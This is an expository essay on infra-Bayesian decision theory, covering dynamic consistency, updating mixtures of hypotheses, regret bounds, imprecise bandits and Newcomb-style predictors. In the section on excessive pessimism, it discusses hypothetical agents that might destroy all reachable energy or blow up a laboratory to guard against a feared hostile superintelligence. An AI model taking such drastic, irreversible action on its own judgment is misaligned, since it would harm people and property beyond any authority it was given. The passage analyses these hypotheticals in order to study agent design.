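An agent whose policy is to always say "heads" has no reason to change its answer after seeing heads or tails, although always saying "tails" guarantees 0.5 instead of 0.25 and is at least as good in both environments. After the agent sees heads, saying "heads" is worth 0.25 and saying "tails" is worth 0, as the table above shows for an agent that planned to say "heads" on tails. After it sees tails, its plan to say "heads" on heads gives offsets of 0.5 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is then worth min(0.5, 0.25) = 0.25, and saying "tails" is worth min(1, 0.25) = 0.25.

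Because of the tie on tails, an agent that always says "heads" could happen to switch to "tails" there, and it would then have a reason to switch on heads as well. A small change in the rewards would remove the tie. If REVERSE HEADS paid 0.6 for "heads" on tails, always saying "heads" would guarantee 0.3, and changing the answer in either branch alone would strictly lower the guarantee, even though always saying "tails" would still guarantee 0.5.

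A Bayesian agent doesn't have this problem in an ordinary environment, because its expected value is a sum with a separate term for each branch, so it can maximize the total by improving each term separately. Under maximin, the worst environment depends on all the branches together, so the agent can settle on a poor combination of choices that no change in a single branch would improve. To find a better combination, it has to compare whole policies, or at least policies that differ in several branches at once.

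What counts as the best policy depends heavily on the belief. *Proofs Section 2.3* includes a result about policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in some. For any such policy in a finite problem, there is an infradistribution under which it beats every policy with different payoffs. Matching the coin earns 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and it is Pareto-optimal among the four deterministic policies. If REVERSE HEADS has an offset of 0.75 from the start, the lower expectation is

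min(value in COPY, value in REVERSE HEADS + 0.75)

Matching is now worth 1 and always saying "tails" is worth 0.5. The agent will keep to whichever plan its belief makes best, so dynamic consistency does not justify that belief.

### Randomised policies

If the agent could randomise, it could guarantee more than 0.5. Suppose it says "tails" on tails, and on heads it says "heads" with probability *p*. Its expected value is 0.5 + 0.5*p* in COPY and 0.75 − 0.5*p* in REVERSE HEADS. These are equal at *p* = 1/4, where the policy guarantees 0.625.

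In the 2020 theory, the agent gets the same result with a deterministic policy that reads a random number generator in the environment. Suppose that on heads the generator tells the agent to say "heads" a quarter of the time and "tails" otherwise. An infra-Bayesian agent follows the instruction after seeing it:

| Instruction | Offset in COPY | Offset in REVERSE HEADS | Value of "heads" | Value of "tails" |
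|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Say "tails" | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The offsets now include what the agent would have said if the generator had given the other instruction. An agent that updated each distribution separately would be indifferent between the two answers, as it was without the generator.

If the agent treats the generator as part of the environment, its belief can describe how reliable the generator is. If the chance of the instruction to say "heads" may be anything from 0.2 to 0.3, the policy guarantees 0.6. If the chance may be anything from 0 to 1, the policy guarantees only 0.25, and the agent should ignore the generator and always say "tails".

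The guarantee also falls if the environment can depend on the instruction. Suppose the chance is again exactly 1/4, but someone can read the generator in advance and choose between COPY and REVERSE HEADS accordingly. With the instruction to say "heads", the agent in effect matches the coin, which guarantees 0.25. With the other instruction, it always says "tails", which guarantees 0.5. The overall guarantee is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4375, which is worse than not randomising. The 2020 theory uses deterministic policies because of cases like this.

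Economists have a related dispute about whether randomising protects against ambiguity. In *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) consider a ticket whose payoff depends on a fair coin toss and a ball drawn from an urn of blue and green balls in unknown proportion. The ticket pays 1 if the ball is blue and the coin lands heads, or if the ball is green and the coin lands tails. If the agent sees the ball first, the ticket becomes a bet on a fair coin whichever colour appears. If it sees the coin first, the ticket becomes a bet on an urn of unknown composition. They assume that only a toss after the draw protects the agent, and they note that other economists disagree. An infra-Bayesian belief can represent either view, depending on whether the belief set allows the ball to depend on the coin. The order in which the agent learns the results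 makes no difference by itself.

### Updating and updateless choice

In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent evaluates every policy using its initial beliefs, picks the best one, and does whatever that policy prescribes for the situation it finds itself in. Because the agent never changes the beliefs it used to choose the policy, it avoids the problem of having to revise its plans.

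Kosoy and Appel prove that belief functions reproduce this choice, with maximin in place of ordinary expected value. They start from a set of environments that may each depend on the agent's whole policy, with a common limit on how much late changes in the policy matter. Under the belief function built from that set, the optimal policies are those with the highest worst-case expected value across the environments. When the set contains a single environment, the agent does exactly what updateless decision theory prescribes. In counterfactual mugging, for example, it pays for the sake of a branch that did not occur.

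In principle, then, updating does not improve the plan, but it lets the agent put off part of the calculation. The twenty-step plan in the earlier example had over a million possible sequences of observations. After ten steps, only about a thousand are still possible, and an agent that has updated needs to plan only for those. The scale and offset of each a-measure summarise everything else.

The agent still has to find the offsets. At every step it misses one branch, and for each a-measure it has to add that branch's probability times what its policy would have earned there. Twenty estimates are far fewer than a million, but each requires the agent to judge how well it would have done in a future it has not planned in detail. If the estimates are wrong, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, as happened with the agent that had the wrong record of its plan. Updating saves work only when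 estimating these values takes less work than writing out the missing parts of the plan.

Appel has since worked on an approximation to updateless choice that measures how an action in one situation affects others. It has terms for the usual effects on the future, for effects on the past, and for effects on other branches. It also has a fourth term, which he had not expected. In the earlier self's view, the later self will predictably choose badly because it ignores the special power of early commitments, and the fourth term corrects for this. The approach is meant for agents that expect such effects to matter rarely and can act on them only to a limited extent.

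### When the current state is enough

In September 2025, Gelb described a class of problems in which the agent doesn't have to remember its plan for other branches, or even its history. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Gelb's version, a crisp supra-Markov decision process, replaces those probabilities with a credal set for each state and action. At every step, any distribution in the set for the current state and action may determine the next state.

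Gelb's example is a population of Sumatran tigers. Each year, a conservation group sees whether the tigers survive and decides whether to manage the population or do nothing. With management, the chance of extinction within the year is 0.06. Without it, the chance is somewhere between 0.08 and 0.2, because the group can't measure how well the tiger subpopulations are connected.

The group can plan backwards from the last year. If *V*ₙ(*s*) is the guaranteed total reward from state *s* with *n* years left, *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for action *a*, and *T*(*s*, *a*) is the credal set for the next state, then

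*V*ₙ(*s*) = max over *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + min over θ in *T*(*s*, *a*) of E_θ[*V*ₙ₋₁(*s*′)]]

Suppose each year is worth 1 while tigers survive and 0 once they are extinct, and managing them for a year subtracts 0.1. With one year left, the group should do nothing and receive 1. With two years left, managing guarantees 0.9 + 0.94 × 1 = 1.84 and doing nothing guarantees 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so the group should manage. What happened in earlier years doesn't affect this calculation. Gelb also proves that if the process never ends and rewards are discounted by a fixed factor each year, some best policy depends only on the current state.

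The agent can ignore history because the model allows a new worst case at each step. This also makes the belief set rectangular, so updating each distribution in the set separately does not give the agent a reason to abandon its original policy.

The model suits the tigers if their connectivity can change from year to year. If connectivity is fixed but unknown, the model guards against sequences of extinction rates that cannot happen. For the coin game, a model whose only state is the face of the coin would allow the same hybrid environments as the rectangular set and would lose the same guarantee.

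Gelb also considers processes in which the agent doesn't see the state. Any crisp hypothesis that comes from a set of environments can take this form. But in the general construction, each state contains an environment and the full history so far, so using states saves no memory unless the problem has more structure. In the coin game, the hidden state would include whether the agent is in COPY or REVERSE HEADS, and the agent would still need offsets to choose correctly.

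An agent can also use these processes to simplify a model it already has. It merges several states into one and gives the merged state a credal set that covers the transitions from all of them. A policy's guarantee in the merged model also holds in the detailed one, so the agent can accept a lower guarantee in exchange for a smaller calculation.

### Whether to obey an earlier plan

The infra-Bayesian agent says "tails" on heads partly because of what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Many decision theorists object that the coin didn't land tails, so those rewards should no longer count. Their principle is called consequentialism in this literature: preferences after an event should depend only on what can still happen. (The term has a different meaning in ethics.)

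Consequentialism conflicts with dynamic consistency in the coin game, as it did with the payment on yellow in the urn. A consequentialist must rank "heads" and "tails" the same way whatever it would have said had the coin landed tails, so it must depart from its earlier preference under at least one of the two plans.

In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein used conflicts of this kind in a broad criticism of ambiguity models. They argued that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding free information or letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision. They thought people choose as they do in Ellsberg's experiments because they misapply habits that work well when someone else can manipulate the odds.

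The comparison with sunk costs is only partly fair to the infra-Bayesian rule. If the agent starts with a credal set and loses 0.2 in every environment before it chooses, both offsets fall by 0.2 and its choice stays the same. Earlier gains and losses affect the choice only if they differ between environments. In the coin game, the agent still doesn't know which environment it is in after the other branch is ruled out, and this uncertainty is what made hedging worthwhile. The objection still has some force, because two agents with the same evidence and the same remaining options may have to act differently.

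Marciano Siniscalchi keeps consequentialism and accepts that preferences change. In his theory of consistent planning, as Gul and Pesendorfer describe it, the agent updates each distribution separately and applies maximin at every decision, but it foresees its later choices and treats them as constraints on its present plan. In the variant of the coin game, such an agent knows that it will say "heads" if it sees heads. If it can give up 0.15 to keep the coin covered, it does so and says "tails", which earns 0.35 in COPY and 0.6 in REVERSE HEADS. An agent that could look at the coin and say "tails" regardless would earn 0.5 and 0.75, but the consistent planner can't choose that plan because it knows it wouldn't follow it.

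DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, rejects the demand that an agent keep to its earlier plan. The argument relies on Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality, which treats a person at different times as separate decision-makers. On this view, a later self has no more duty to carry out an earlier self's plan than to carry out a stranger's. DiGiovanni presents the view as a standard for what counts as choosing well, so the fact that the earlier self expected a lower guarantee does not refute it. The designer of an agent still has a reason to prefer one that keeps to its plan, since the designer, like the earlier self, evaluates the agent from the start.

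Hanany and Klibanoff defend dynamic consistency by arguing that it justifies Bayes' rule. If an agent maximises expected utility and must hold a single probability distribution after each event, dynamic consistency implies that the new distribution is the Bayesian one. They consider it natural to impose the same requirement on agents with sets of distributions and see which update rules satisfy it. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* also requires closure, meaning that an agent's preferences should stay in the same class after an update. The infra-Bayesian rule meets this requirement only in the larger class of infradistributions, while Hanany and Klibanoff's rule meets it with credal sets by discarding some distributions. For example, an agent that plans to say "tails" on tails could keep only the mixtures that give REVERSE HEADS a probability of at least one half. After heads, "tails"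 would then be worth at least 0.5 and "heads" might be worth nothing.

Kosoy argues for consistency from learning theory, where guarantees concern a whole policy as judged from the prior. The argument is sound for an agent built to meet such a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the abandoned plan would have earned more. In the variant, an agent that switches to "heads" earns 1 in COPY instead of 0.5, and it loses by switching only in REVERSE HEADS.

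Gul and Pesendorfer try to keep both principles by dropping the assumption that a bet's value doesn't depend on the order in which the agent learns the facts. Their agent evaluates every plan backwards, so it never wants to bind its later self, and its updated belief ignores branches that did not occur. They also require that not all news can be bad news, meaning that a bet worth at most some amount after every possible observation must be worth at most that amount beforehand. Separate updating violates this in the dilation example, where the value of a ticket on a fair coin falls from 0.5 to 0 whatever the agent hears.

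Their rule divides a block of ambiguous probability only when the news distinguishes between its states, and it gives each part a share proportional to its number of states. In the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, the block for black and yellow has probability 2/3. If the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow, the rule splits this block into 1/3 for black and 1/3 for yellow. If the ball is not yellow, red and black then each have probability 1/2, so the agent is indifferent between the two tickets however much yellow pays.

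The drawback of this approach appears when yellow pays 1. If no news comes before the choice, the red ticket guarantees 1/3 and the black one 2/3, and Gul and Pesendorfer's agent values them at those amounts. If the news will come first, the agent values both plans at 1/2. It is consistent by its own standard, but it may choose the red ticket, which would halve its guarantee under the original set. Their rule also applies only to a certain kind of credal set, which includes the urn but not the coin game with independent tosses.

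A different response is to ask for less consistency. *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency* reconsiders the economist Peter Hammond's consistency argument for expected utility. The chapter proposes a weaker requirement and finds that models with sets of distributions meet it when the information reduces imprecision. In the urn, learning how many balls are black would reduce imprecision, but learning which ball someone drew would not. Suppose the agent learns whether there are more than 30 black balls and has no probability for either answer. Its overall guarantee is the smaller of its guarantees under the two answers, so improving its choice under one answer can't lower the overall guarantee. Likewise, learning whether the environment is COPY or REVERSE HEADS would cause no conflict. The conflict arises when the agent learns how the coin landed and still doesn't know the environment.

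It is also doubtful that an agent with limited computing power needs full consistency. Such an agent can't evaluate its whole policy at the start, so the plan it is supposed to follow may be poor, and in the coin game following it can keep the agent at 0.25. The agent may also make better estimates later, with more time to think, and a strict rule would bind it to the earlier ones. Kosoy has said she isn't sure that the theory's guarantees required an update rule, and that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice. A learning algorithm can meet a guarantee without being consistent at every step, as long as it loses little in total by departing from the best plan.

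## Updating a prior over several hypotheses

A learning agent needs more than one hypothesis and a way to favour the ones the evidence supports. The 2020 theory uses a probabilistic mixture for this. If hypothesis *i* has lower expectation *h*ᵢ and prior probability ζᵢ, the lower expectation of *f* under the agent's overall belief is Σ ζᵢ*h*ᵢ(*f*).

### The mixture theorem

Suppose the agent observes an event *L*, with off-event value *g*. It could update the mixture as one belief, or it could update each hypothesis on its own and then adjust the weights. Diffractor and Vanessa prove that the two procedures agree, in a theorem they call InfraBayes:

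*h*′(*f*) = Σ ζᵢ*P*ᵢ*h*ᵢ′(*f*) / Σ ζᵢ*P*ᵢ

Here *h*ᵢ′ is hypothesis *i* after its own update, and *P*ᵢ is the divisor from that update. The proof uses the identity from the single-hypothesis case, *h*ᵢ(*Lf* + (1 − *L*)*g*) = *c*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ · *h*ᵢ′(*f*). Multiplying by ζᵢ and adding over the hypotheses gives the value of the whole plan under the mixture:

Σ ζᵢ*c*ᵢ + Σ ζᵢ*P*ᵢ*h*ᵢ′(*f*)

The first sum doesn't depend on *f*, so normalisation subtracts it and then divides by the value of the second sum when *f* is 1 everywhere, which is Σ ζᵢ*P*ᵢ.

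The new weight of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior weight times its *P*ᵢ. If every hypothesis is a single distribution, each *P*ᵢ is the probability of the event and the theorem reduces to Bayes' rule. If a hypothesis is a credal set, its *P*ᵢ measures how much of its guarantee depends on what happens inside the event, so its new weight also depends on *g*.

Suppose two hypotheses have equal prior weights. The first gives the event a probability of exactly 0.5, and the second allows any probability from 0.01 to 0.2. If *g* is constant outside the event, the second hypothesis has *P* = 0.01 + 0.19*g*.

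| Off-event value | *P*, first hypothesis | *P*, second hypothesis | New weight, first | New weight, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

When *g* is 0, the agent can earn something only if the event occurs, so the worst distribution in the second hypothesis is the one that makes the event least likely, and only 0.01 is at stake. When *g* is 1, the agent has the full reward outside the event and can only lose if the event occurs, so the worst distribution is the one that makes the event most likely, and 0.2 is at stake.

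The difference can change a decision. Suppose that after the event the agent chooses between two options. Option X earns 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second, while option Y earns 0.4 under the first and 0.9 under the second.

| Off-event value | X after the update | Y after the update | Plan to take X, before | Plan to take Y, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 | 0.410 | 0.1505 | 0.1045 |
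| 1 | 0.457 | 0.543 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The agent takes X in the first case and Y in the second, as its original plan would have prescribed. An agent that always used the weights 0.98 and 0.02 would take X in both cases, which would lower its guarantee from 0.84 to 0.81 when *g* is 1.

These weights depend on *g* as well as on the evidence, so they are not degrees of confidence. Suppose an empty hypothesis, which places no constraints on ten coin tosses, and a fair-coin hypothesis again have equal priors. The agent then sees a particular sequence of ten results, which has probability 1/1024 under the fair-coin hypothesis. If *g* is 0, the empty hypothesis has *P* = 0 and loses all its weight. If *g* is 1, it has *P* = 1 and ends with a weight of 1024/1025. The evidence is the same in both cases, but *g* changes how much the agent can lose under the empty hypothesis.

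Reweighting reduces the influence of hypotheses under which little was at stake on the event, which updating each hypothesis separately does not do. Diffractor and Vanessa say that much the same result holds for belief functions, where the agent's policy affects what it sees.

### Hypotheses that drop out of the choice

Suppose one hypothesis, with prior weight ζ₀, gives every policy the same value *k*. The mixture values a policy π at

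ζ₀*k* + Σ ζᵢ*v*ᵢ(π)

where *v*ᵢ(π) is the policy's lower expectation under hypothesis *i* and the sum covers the other hypotheses. The first term is the same for every policy, so the agent chooses as if the hypothesis were not there. This is true whether *k* is 0 because a meteor will kill everyone or 1 because everyone will be happy for ever. An agent that gives "you are doomed anyway" a prior weight of 99% makes the same choices as one that gives it no weight, provided that their relative weights for the other hypotheses are the same.

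An update can also bring a hypothesis to this point. If *P*ᵢ is 0, then nothing the agent does after the event can change its guarantee under hypothesis *i*, and by the theorem the hypothesis gets a new weight of 0. An agent with a broad prior therefore avoids the indifference that *P* = 0 causes under a single hypothesis, as long as its actions still matter under at least one of its hypotheses.

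The cancellation is exact only if the doom is the same for every policy, so threats aimed at particular actions don't cancel. A reader of the 2020 introduction pointed out that for any action one can imagine a hidden superintelligence that will ruin the world if the agent takes it. Appel worked out an extreme version, in which each hypothesis gives a value of 1 if the agent carries out one exact sequence of actions and 0 otherwise. Carrying out sequence *i* is then worth ζᵢ, so the agent obeys whichever threat has the highest prior weight. Appel noted that the same happens with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The problem therefore comes from the prior rather than from maximin, although maximin doesn't solve it.

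A harder case is an agent that fears a hostile superintelligence. Such a superintelligence would need energy to do harm, so the agent might destroy all the energy it can reach to leave less for the superintelligence. The hypothesis that the superintelligence exists still affects the agent's choice, because destroying energy raises the expected utility the agent can guarantee under that hypothesis.

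Appel's reply compares two actions under two hypotheses. One hypothesis, with prior weight *p*, is that the world is ordinary. The other, with prior weight 1 − *p*, is that the possible harm grows with the available energy.

| Action | Harm grows with energy | Ordinary world |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the energy | *a* | *b* |
| Act normally | 0 | 1 |

Acting normally is worth *p*, and destroying the energy is worth (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*. The agent therefore acts normally exactly when

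*p*(1 − *b*) > (1 − *p*)*a*

The left side is the expected loss from destroying energy in an ordinary world, and the right side is the expected gain from destroying it in the dangerous one. If destroying the energy leaves the agent with the same value *u* in both worlds, the condition reduces to *p* > *u*. An agent that would get a value of only 0.1 from destroying the energy would behave normally if it gave the ordinary world a weight above 10%. If a Knightian union replaced the prior, the agent would destroy the energy whenever *a* and *b* were both positive.

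Appel expected that the best policy would be to act normally and start destroying energy only if things began to go badly. The calculation shows that the agent need not be paranoid, but whether it acts sanely depends on *p*.

### The charge of excessive pessimism

Several readers of the 2020 posts objected that the worst case can be arbitrarily far from the average case, so a policy chosen for the worst case may do poorly in every situation the agent is likely to meet. One reader gave the example of an agent that understands most of the world but not one kind of particle, while someone in a physics laboratory processes data from that particle on a badly secured computer. Because the agent knows nothing about the data, it must allow for the possibility that they contain an attack and that the computer now runs a hostile superintelligence, so it might consider it prudent to blow up the laboratory.

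The caution also does not make the agent completely safe. If the true environment lies outside all of the agent's hypotheses, the worst case it prepared for is not the real worst case, and it has sacrificed average performance without gaining a guarantee. Rohin Shah added that he saw nothing in the mathematics that forces worst-case reasoning, and that human risk aversion looks quite different.

David Matolcsi, who had spent three and a half months studying the theory on a research fellowship, wrote in a critical review in February 2023 that it had many definitions and conjectures but very few theorems showing that infra-Bayesian agents have a good property that AIXI lacks. He didn't object to caution itself, and thought that preparing for the worst was a recognisable part of how people make decisions. For environments outside the hypothesis class, he thought the theory improved on classical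 learning theory, but he was unsure by how much.

Matolcsi considered traps (actions that do irreversible harm) the most serious defect of AIXI as a model of a real agent. With some priors, AIXI repeats one action forever because it expects any other to kill it, so it never learns whether that expectation was justified. He noted that infra-Bayesianism was not designed to solve this problem. The problem strengthens the charge of pessimism against infra-Bayesianism, since an agent that assumes the worst has at least as much reason to avoid trying other actions.

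Kosoy replies, as she did to the reader who worried about a stroke, that the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. One of its hypotheses can be that the computer in the laboratory will keep behaving like a computer. If that hypothesis has enough weight, the calculation about energy applies here too, and the laboratory survives. Kosoy compares the rule to reasoning from the axioms of a theory in logic, which may hold in many models. By assuming the least favourable model, the agent secures every gain it could prove from the axioms.

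She also argues that planning for the average case requires the false certainty she finds in Bayesian agents generally. The usual defence of Solomonoff induction, the prior that AIXI uses, is that the universe is simple. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, so a simple universe can't contain an agent that uses it. An agent that used a computable version would have to assume that the universe is both simple and easy to compute, and the second assumption is false. Hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified don't need the second assumption.

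Kosoy replied to Shah that worst-case reasoning yields guarantees and best-case reasoning yields nothing comparable. She also described an unpublished theorem that practically any guarantee can be put in maximin form. Suppose a designer has a list of increasingly strict requirements on a policy and wants the agent to meet the strictest one it can. According to the theorem, under mild conditions, there is a single infra-Bayesian hypothesis whose best policy meets that requirement. If the theorem is right, the charge of pessimism is an objection to the designer's choice of guarantee. Without a published proof, it is hard to say how much the mild conditions exclude.

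### What a learning guarantee promises

Kosoy's answer depends on the difference between what an agent can and can't learn, and learning theory makes this precise with the notion of regret. Let *v*ᵢ* be the highest lower expectation that any policy has under hypothesis *i*. The regret of a policy π under that hypothesis is *v*ᵢ* − *v*ᵢ(π), the part of the guarantee that the agent gives up because it did not know from the start that the hypothesis was true. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some way of choosing policies makes the regret tend to 0 under every hypothesis in the class as the agent's horizon grows longer. (The theory usually lengthens the horizon by moving the discount factor towards 1, and it scales total reward to stay between 0 and 1.)

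Now suppose that the true environment belongs to the set that hypothesis *i* describes. Its expected value under π can't be lower than the minimum over the set, so

true expected value ≥ *v*ᵢ(π) = *v*ᵢ* − regret

With a long enough horizon, the agent earns almost *v*ᵢ* or more. It doesn't have to identify the true environment, which may be too complex for it to represent. If the environment satisfies several hypotheses in the class, the agent earns almost the highest of their *v*ᵢ* values or more.

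Appel explained the difference between learnable and unlearnable ignorance with two coins. An agent earns 1 for each toss it predicts correctly. The first coin has a fixed but unknown bias. If it lands heads 80% of the time, an agent that predicts whichever face has come up more often soon earns about 0.8 per toss. The second coin may have a different bias at every toss, so past tosses give no information about future ones. For any deterministic prediction method, the set of possibilities includes one in which every prediction is wrong, so the agent's guaranteed earnings are 0.

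An agent with a prior over both hypotheses predicts as if the bias were fixed. Every deterministic policy has value 0 under the second hypothesis, so that hypothesis does not affect which of these policies the agent chooses. Unlearnable hypotheses of this kind are therefore harmless.

The agent's designer still has to put whatever the agent can learn into the prior and leave only what it can't learn to the credal sets. If a single hypothesis contains every fixed bias from 0 to 1, the agent is guaranteed only about 0.5 per toss, because the bias might be exactly one half. If each bias is a separate hypothesis, the agent is guaranteed 0.8 per toss when the bias is 0.8.

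If the agent has a source of random numbers that the second coin can't anticipate, it can earn 0.5 per toss by guessing at random, even if the bias keeps changing. The second hypothesis then affects which policy is best, but the agent can still do nearly as well as possible under both hypotheses. It can use an algorithm for adversarial bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and the rewards may follow any pattern. Over *N* rounds with *K* arms, the best of these algorithms earn less than the best single arm by an amount of order √(*KN*). Here the arms are the two predictions, "heads" and "tails", so √(*KN*) is about 141 for 10,000 tosses. The agent therefore earns 8,000 minus some multiple of 141 if the bias is fixed at 0.8, and at least 5,000 minus the same amount if the bias keeps changing.

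The same method handles any finite list of hypotheses if time is divided into episodes and nothing carries over between them. The agent treats the best policy for each hypothesis as an arm. If the true environment satisfies one of *K* hypotheses, then after *N* episodes the average shortfall from that hypothesis's guarantee is of order √(*K*/*N*). Kosoy regards this as a proof that learning is possible and not as a serious algorithm, because the agent tries whole policies and learns nothing about one from the results of another. Going from a hundred hypotheses to a million would multiply the number of episodes it needs to reach the same average shortfall by ten thousand.

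### Learnability and regret bounds

In August 2025, Gelb described what an agent gains by maximising against a prior when a class of hypotheses is learnable. She assumes that the hypotheses are crisp and that there are finitely many actions and observations. If the reward is also continuous, meaning that events in the distant future matter little, a best policy exists for any prior. If the class is countable and learnable, and the prior gives every hypothesis positive weight, any agent that follows the best policies for that prior learns the class.

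The second result has a short proof. By assumption, some policies make every regret tend to 0. Each regret is at most 1 and the prior weights add up to 1, so the weighted average of the regrets tends to 0 as well. The agent's own policy has the highest weighted value, hence the lowest weighted regret, so its average also tends to 0. No regret is negative, which means that

regret under hypothesis *i* ≤ (average regret) / ζᵢ

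and each individual regret must tend to 0 too. The inequality also shows what a small prior weight costs. If the average regret is 0.001, a hypothesis with weight 0.5 has a regret of at most 0.002, while one with weight 0.01 may have a regret of 0.1.

Gelb's theorem gives no rate, and it doesn't say which classes are learnable. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, takes up both questions for a simple kind of problem. Her starting point is the ordinary stochastic bandit, in which each arm pays rewards from a fixed, unknown distribution. The standard algorithm is called UCB, for upper confidence bound. In each of *N* rounds it picks the arm with the highest value of

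average reward so far + 2√(ln *N* / *t*)

where *t* is the number of times it has tried the arm. The second term makes the estimate optimistic, and more so for arms the agent has rarely tried. If the optimism is justified, the agent has found a good arm. If not, the agent gets information that lowers the estimate, and this can't happen to the same arm very often.

With *K* arms and rewards between −1 and 1, UCB has a total regret of at most 8√(*KN* ln *N*) + 3*K* over *N* rounds. For ten arms, this bound is about 94,000 over a million rounds, or 0.094 per round, and about 0.011 per round over a hundred million. No algorithm can improve much on this in general, since every policy has a regret of at least √(*KN*)/10 on some problem. If the best arm beats the next best by a clear margin *m*, the bound falls to 16*K* ln *N* / *m* + 3*K*. With a margin of 0.5, the ten-armed agent loses at most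 about 4,450 in a million rounds.

Kosoy replaces each arm's unknown distribution with an unknown credal set. In every round, the agent picks an arm, and an adversary then picks any distribution from that arm's set. The agent knows only a class of hypotheses about which sets go with which arms. Over *N* rounds, regret is *N* times the best guarantee of any arm, minus the agent's expected total reward. It can be negative because the adversary may pick distributions that yield more than the guarantee.

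Kosoy gives an algorithm for certain natural classes of imprecise bandits that loosely resemble linear bandits, proves an upper bound on its regret, and separately analyzes problems that have a clear margin. In a linear bandit, the expected reward is a linear function of *D* known features of the arm, so an agent can learn about infinitely many arms at once. Earlier work had shown that worst-case regret in linear bandits must grow at least in proportion to *D*√*N*. Linear bandits are a special case of imprecise bandits, so this lower bound also applies to any algorithm for the whole setting.

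Her algorithm builds on UCB, so the agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, because it will find out if it is wrong. It still assumes the worst about whatever the true hypothesis leaves open. This answers the charge of pessimism better than the general argument does, because it concerns a fully specified agent with a proven limit on how much it can lose.

*Infra-Bayesianism*, LessWrong's index of writing on the theory, also lists an April 2025 paper by Appel and Kosoy on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory. Decision-estimation theory studies how much reward an agent must give up to learn enough to choose well, and it applies to a much wider range of problems than bandits. The bandit thesis and this paper both appeared after Matolcsi complained about the shortage of theorems, so the complaint is now somewhat weaker.

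### Loose hypotheses and traps

A regret bound compares the agent's reward with a guaranteed reward, which may be far below what the agent could have earned. Suppose the first of two arms gives a reward of 1 with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and the second does so with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The second arm has the better guarantee, 0.5 per round against 0.4. If the first arm gives the reward 90% of the time, an agent that always picks the second may average only 0.5 per round and still have no regret. The agent would do better if its class also contained a narrower hypothesis, under which the first arm gives the reward at least 80% of the time. But every hypothesis the designer adds takes prior weight from the others, and the regret bound for each hypothesis gets worse as its weight shrinks.

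The prior needs a justification. One reader asked how an agent can assign probabilities to hypotheses when it uses credal sets because it can't assign probabilities to environments. Kosoy suggested starting from a simplicity prior over exact descriptions of the world, which is impossible to compute with, and replacing each description with a looser hypothesis that the agent can handle. The probabilities carry over to the looser hypotheses. She also allows the designer to replace the prior with a credal set of priors, which covers both average regret and worst-case regret as special cases. Neither proposal specifies how loose each hypothesis should be, which determines how cautious the agent is.

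Traps can make a class of hypotheses unlearnable. For example, suppose pressing a button either pays 1 in every round from then on or destroys the agent, while leaving it alone pays 0.3 per round. An agent that presses the button has a regret of 0.3 per round if it is deadly, and one that never presses it has a regret of 0.7 per round if it is harmless. Nothing the agent sees before pressing distinguishes the two cases, so no policy can make both regrets vanish. Kosoy says that infra-Bayesianism deals with non-realizability and leaves traps to other methods. Her sufficient condition for learnability is roughly that there are no traps. In this example, an infra-Bayesian agent presses the button if it gives the deadly hypothesis a weight below 0.7 and otherwise never presses it, just as a Bayesian agent would.

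## Choosing when a predictor reads the policy

An ordinary environment responds only to the history and the agent's latest action, whereas a predictor can respond to the agent's whole policy. In Newcomb's problem, Omega predicts whether the agent will take one box or both, then decides whether to fill the opaque box. An ordinary environment can still reproduce the outcomes, because the agent learns what is in the opaque box only after choosing. The environment can make that box full if the agent takes it alone and empty if the agent takes both. An ordinary environment cannot reproduce the outcomes of a problem in which Omega flips a coin and, on tails, pays an amount that depends on what the agent would have done on heads.

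A belief function can represent both problems directly. But most of reinforcement learning deals with environments that respond only to actions, so Kosoy and Appel translated problems with predictors into that form. Their translation uses Nirvana, a fictitious and very good outcome that the agent receives whenever it proves a prediction false. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) explains that this lets the environment respond only to actions while the result still depends on the policy.

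### The Nirvana construction

Let *e*(*o* | *h*, *a*, π) be the probability of observation *o* after history *h* and action *a*, when the predictor has correctly read the agent's policy π. The construction has four steps:

1. List every deterministic policy π′ that the predictor could have forecast.
2. For each one, write an environment *e*_π′ in which the forecast is fixed: *e*_π′(*o* | *h*, *a*) = *e*(*o* | *h*, *a*, π′). This is an ordinary environment, because π′ stays the same whatever the agent does.
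3. Change each environment so that if the agent's action differs from π′(*h*), the next observation is Nirvana. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* defines Nirvana as a special observation that counts as infinite reward and ends the history.
4. Put all these environments in one set, without probabilities, and apply maximin.

If *U* is the reward function, the value of a policy π is then

*V*(π) = min over π′ of E[*U* | π, *e*_π′]

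In the environment where π′ equals π, the agent never departs from the forecast, so it gets exactly what π earns against a correct predictor. In any other environment where it has some chance of departing from the forecast, its expected value is infinite, and the minimum is never there. If this removes every false forecast, *V*(π) is the true value of π against the predictor. (Some false forecasts never come to light, and the construction can then fail.)

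### Newcomb's problem

A transparent box holds 1. An opaque box holds 10 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if Omega predicted that it would take both. Omega's predictions are always right. The agent has two policies, usually called one-boxing and two-boxing, so the construction needs two environments.

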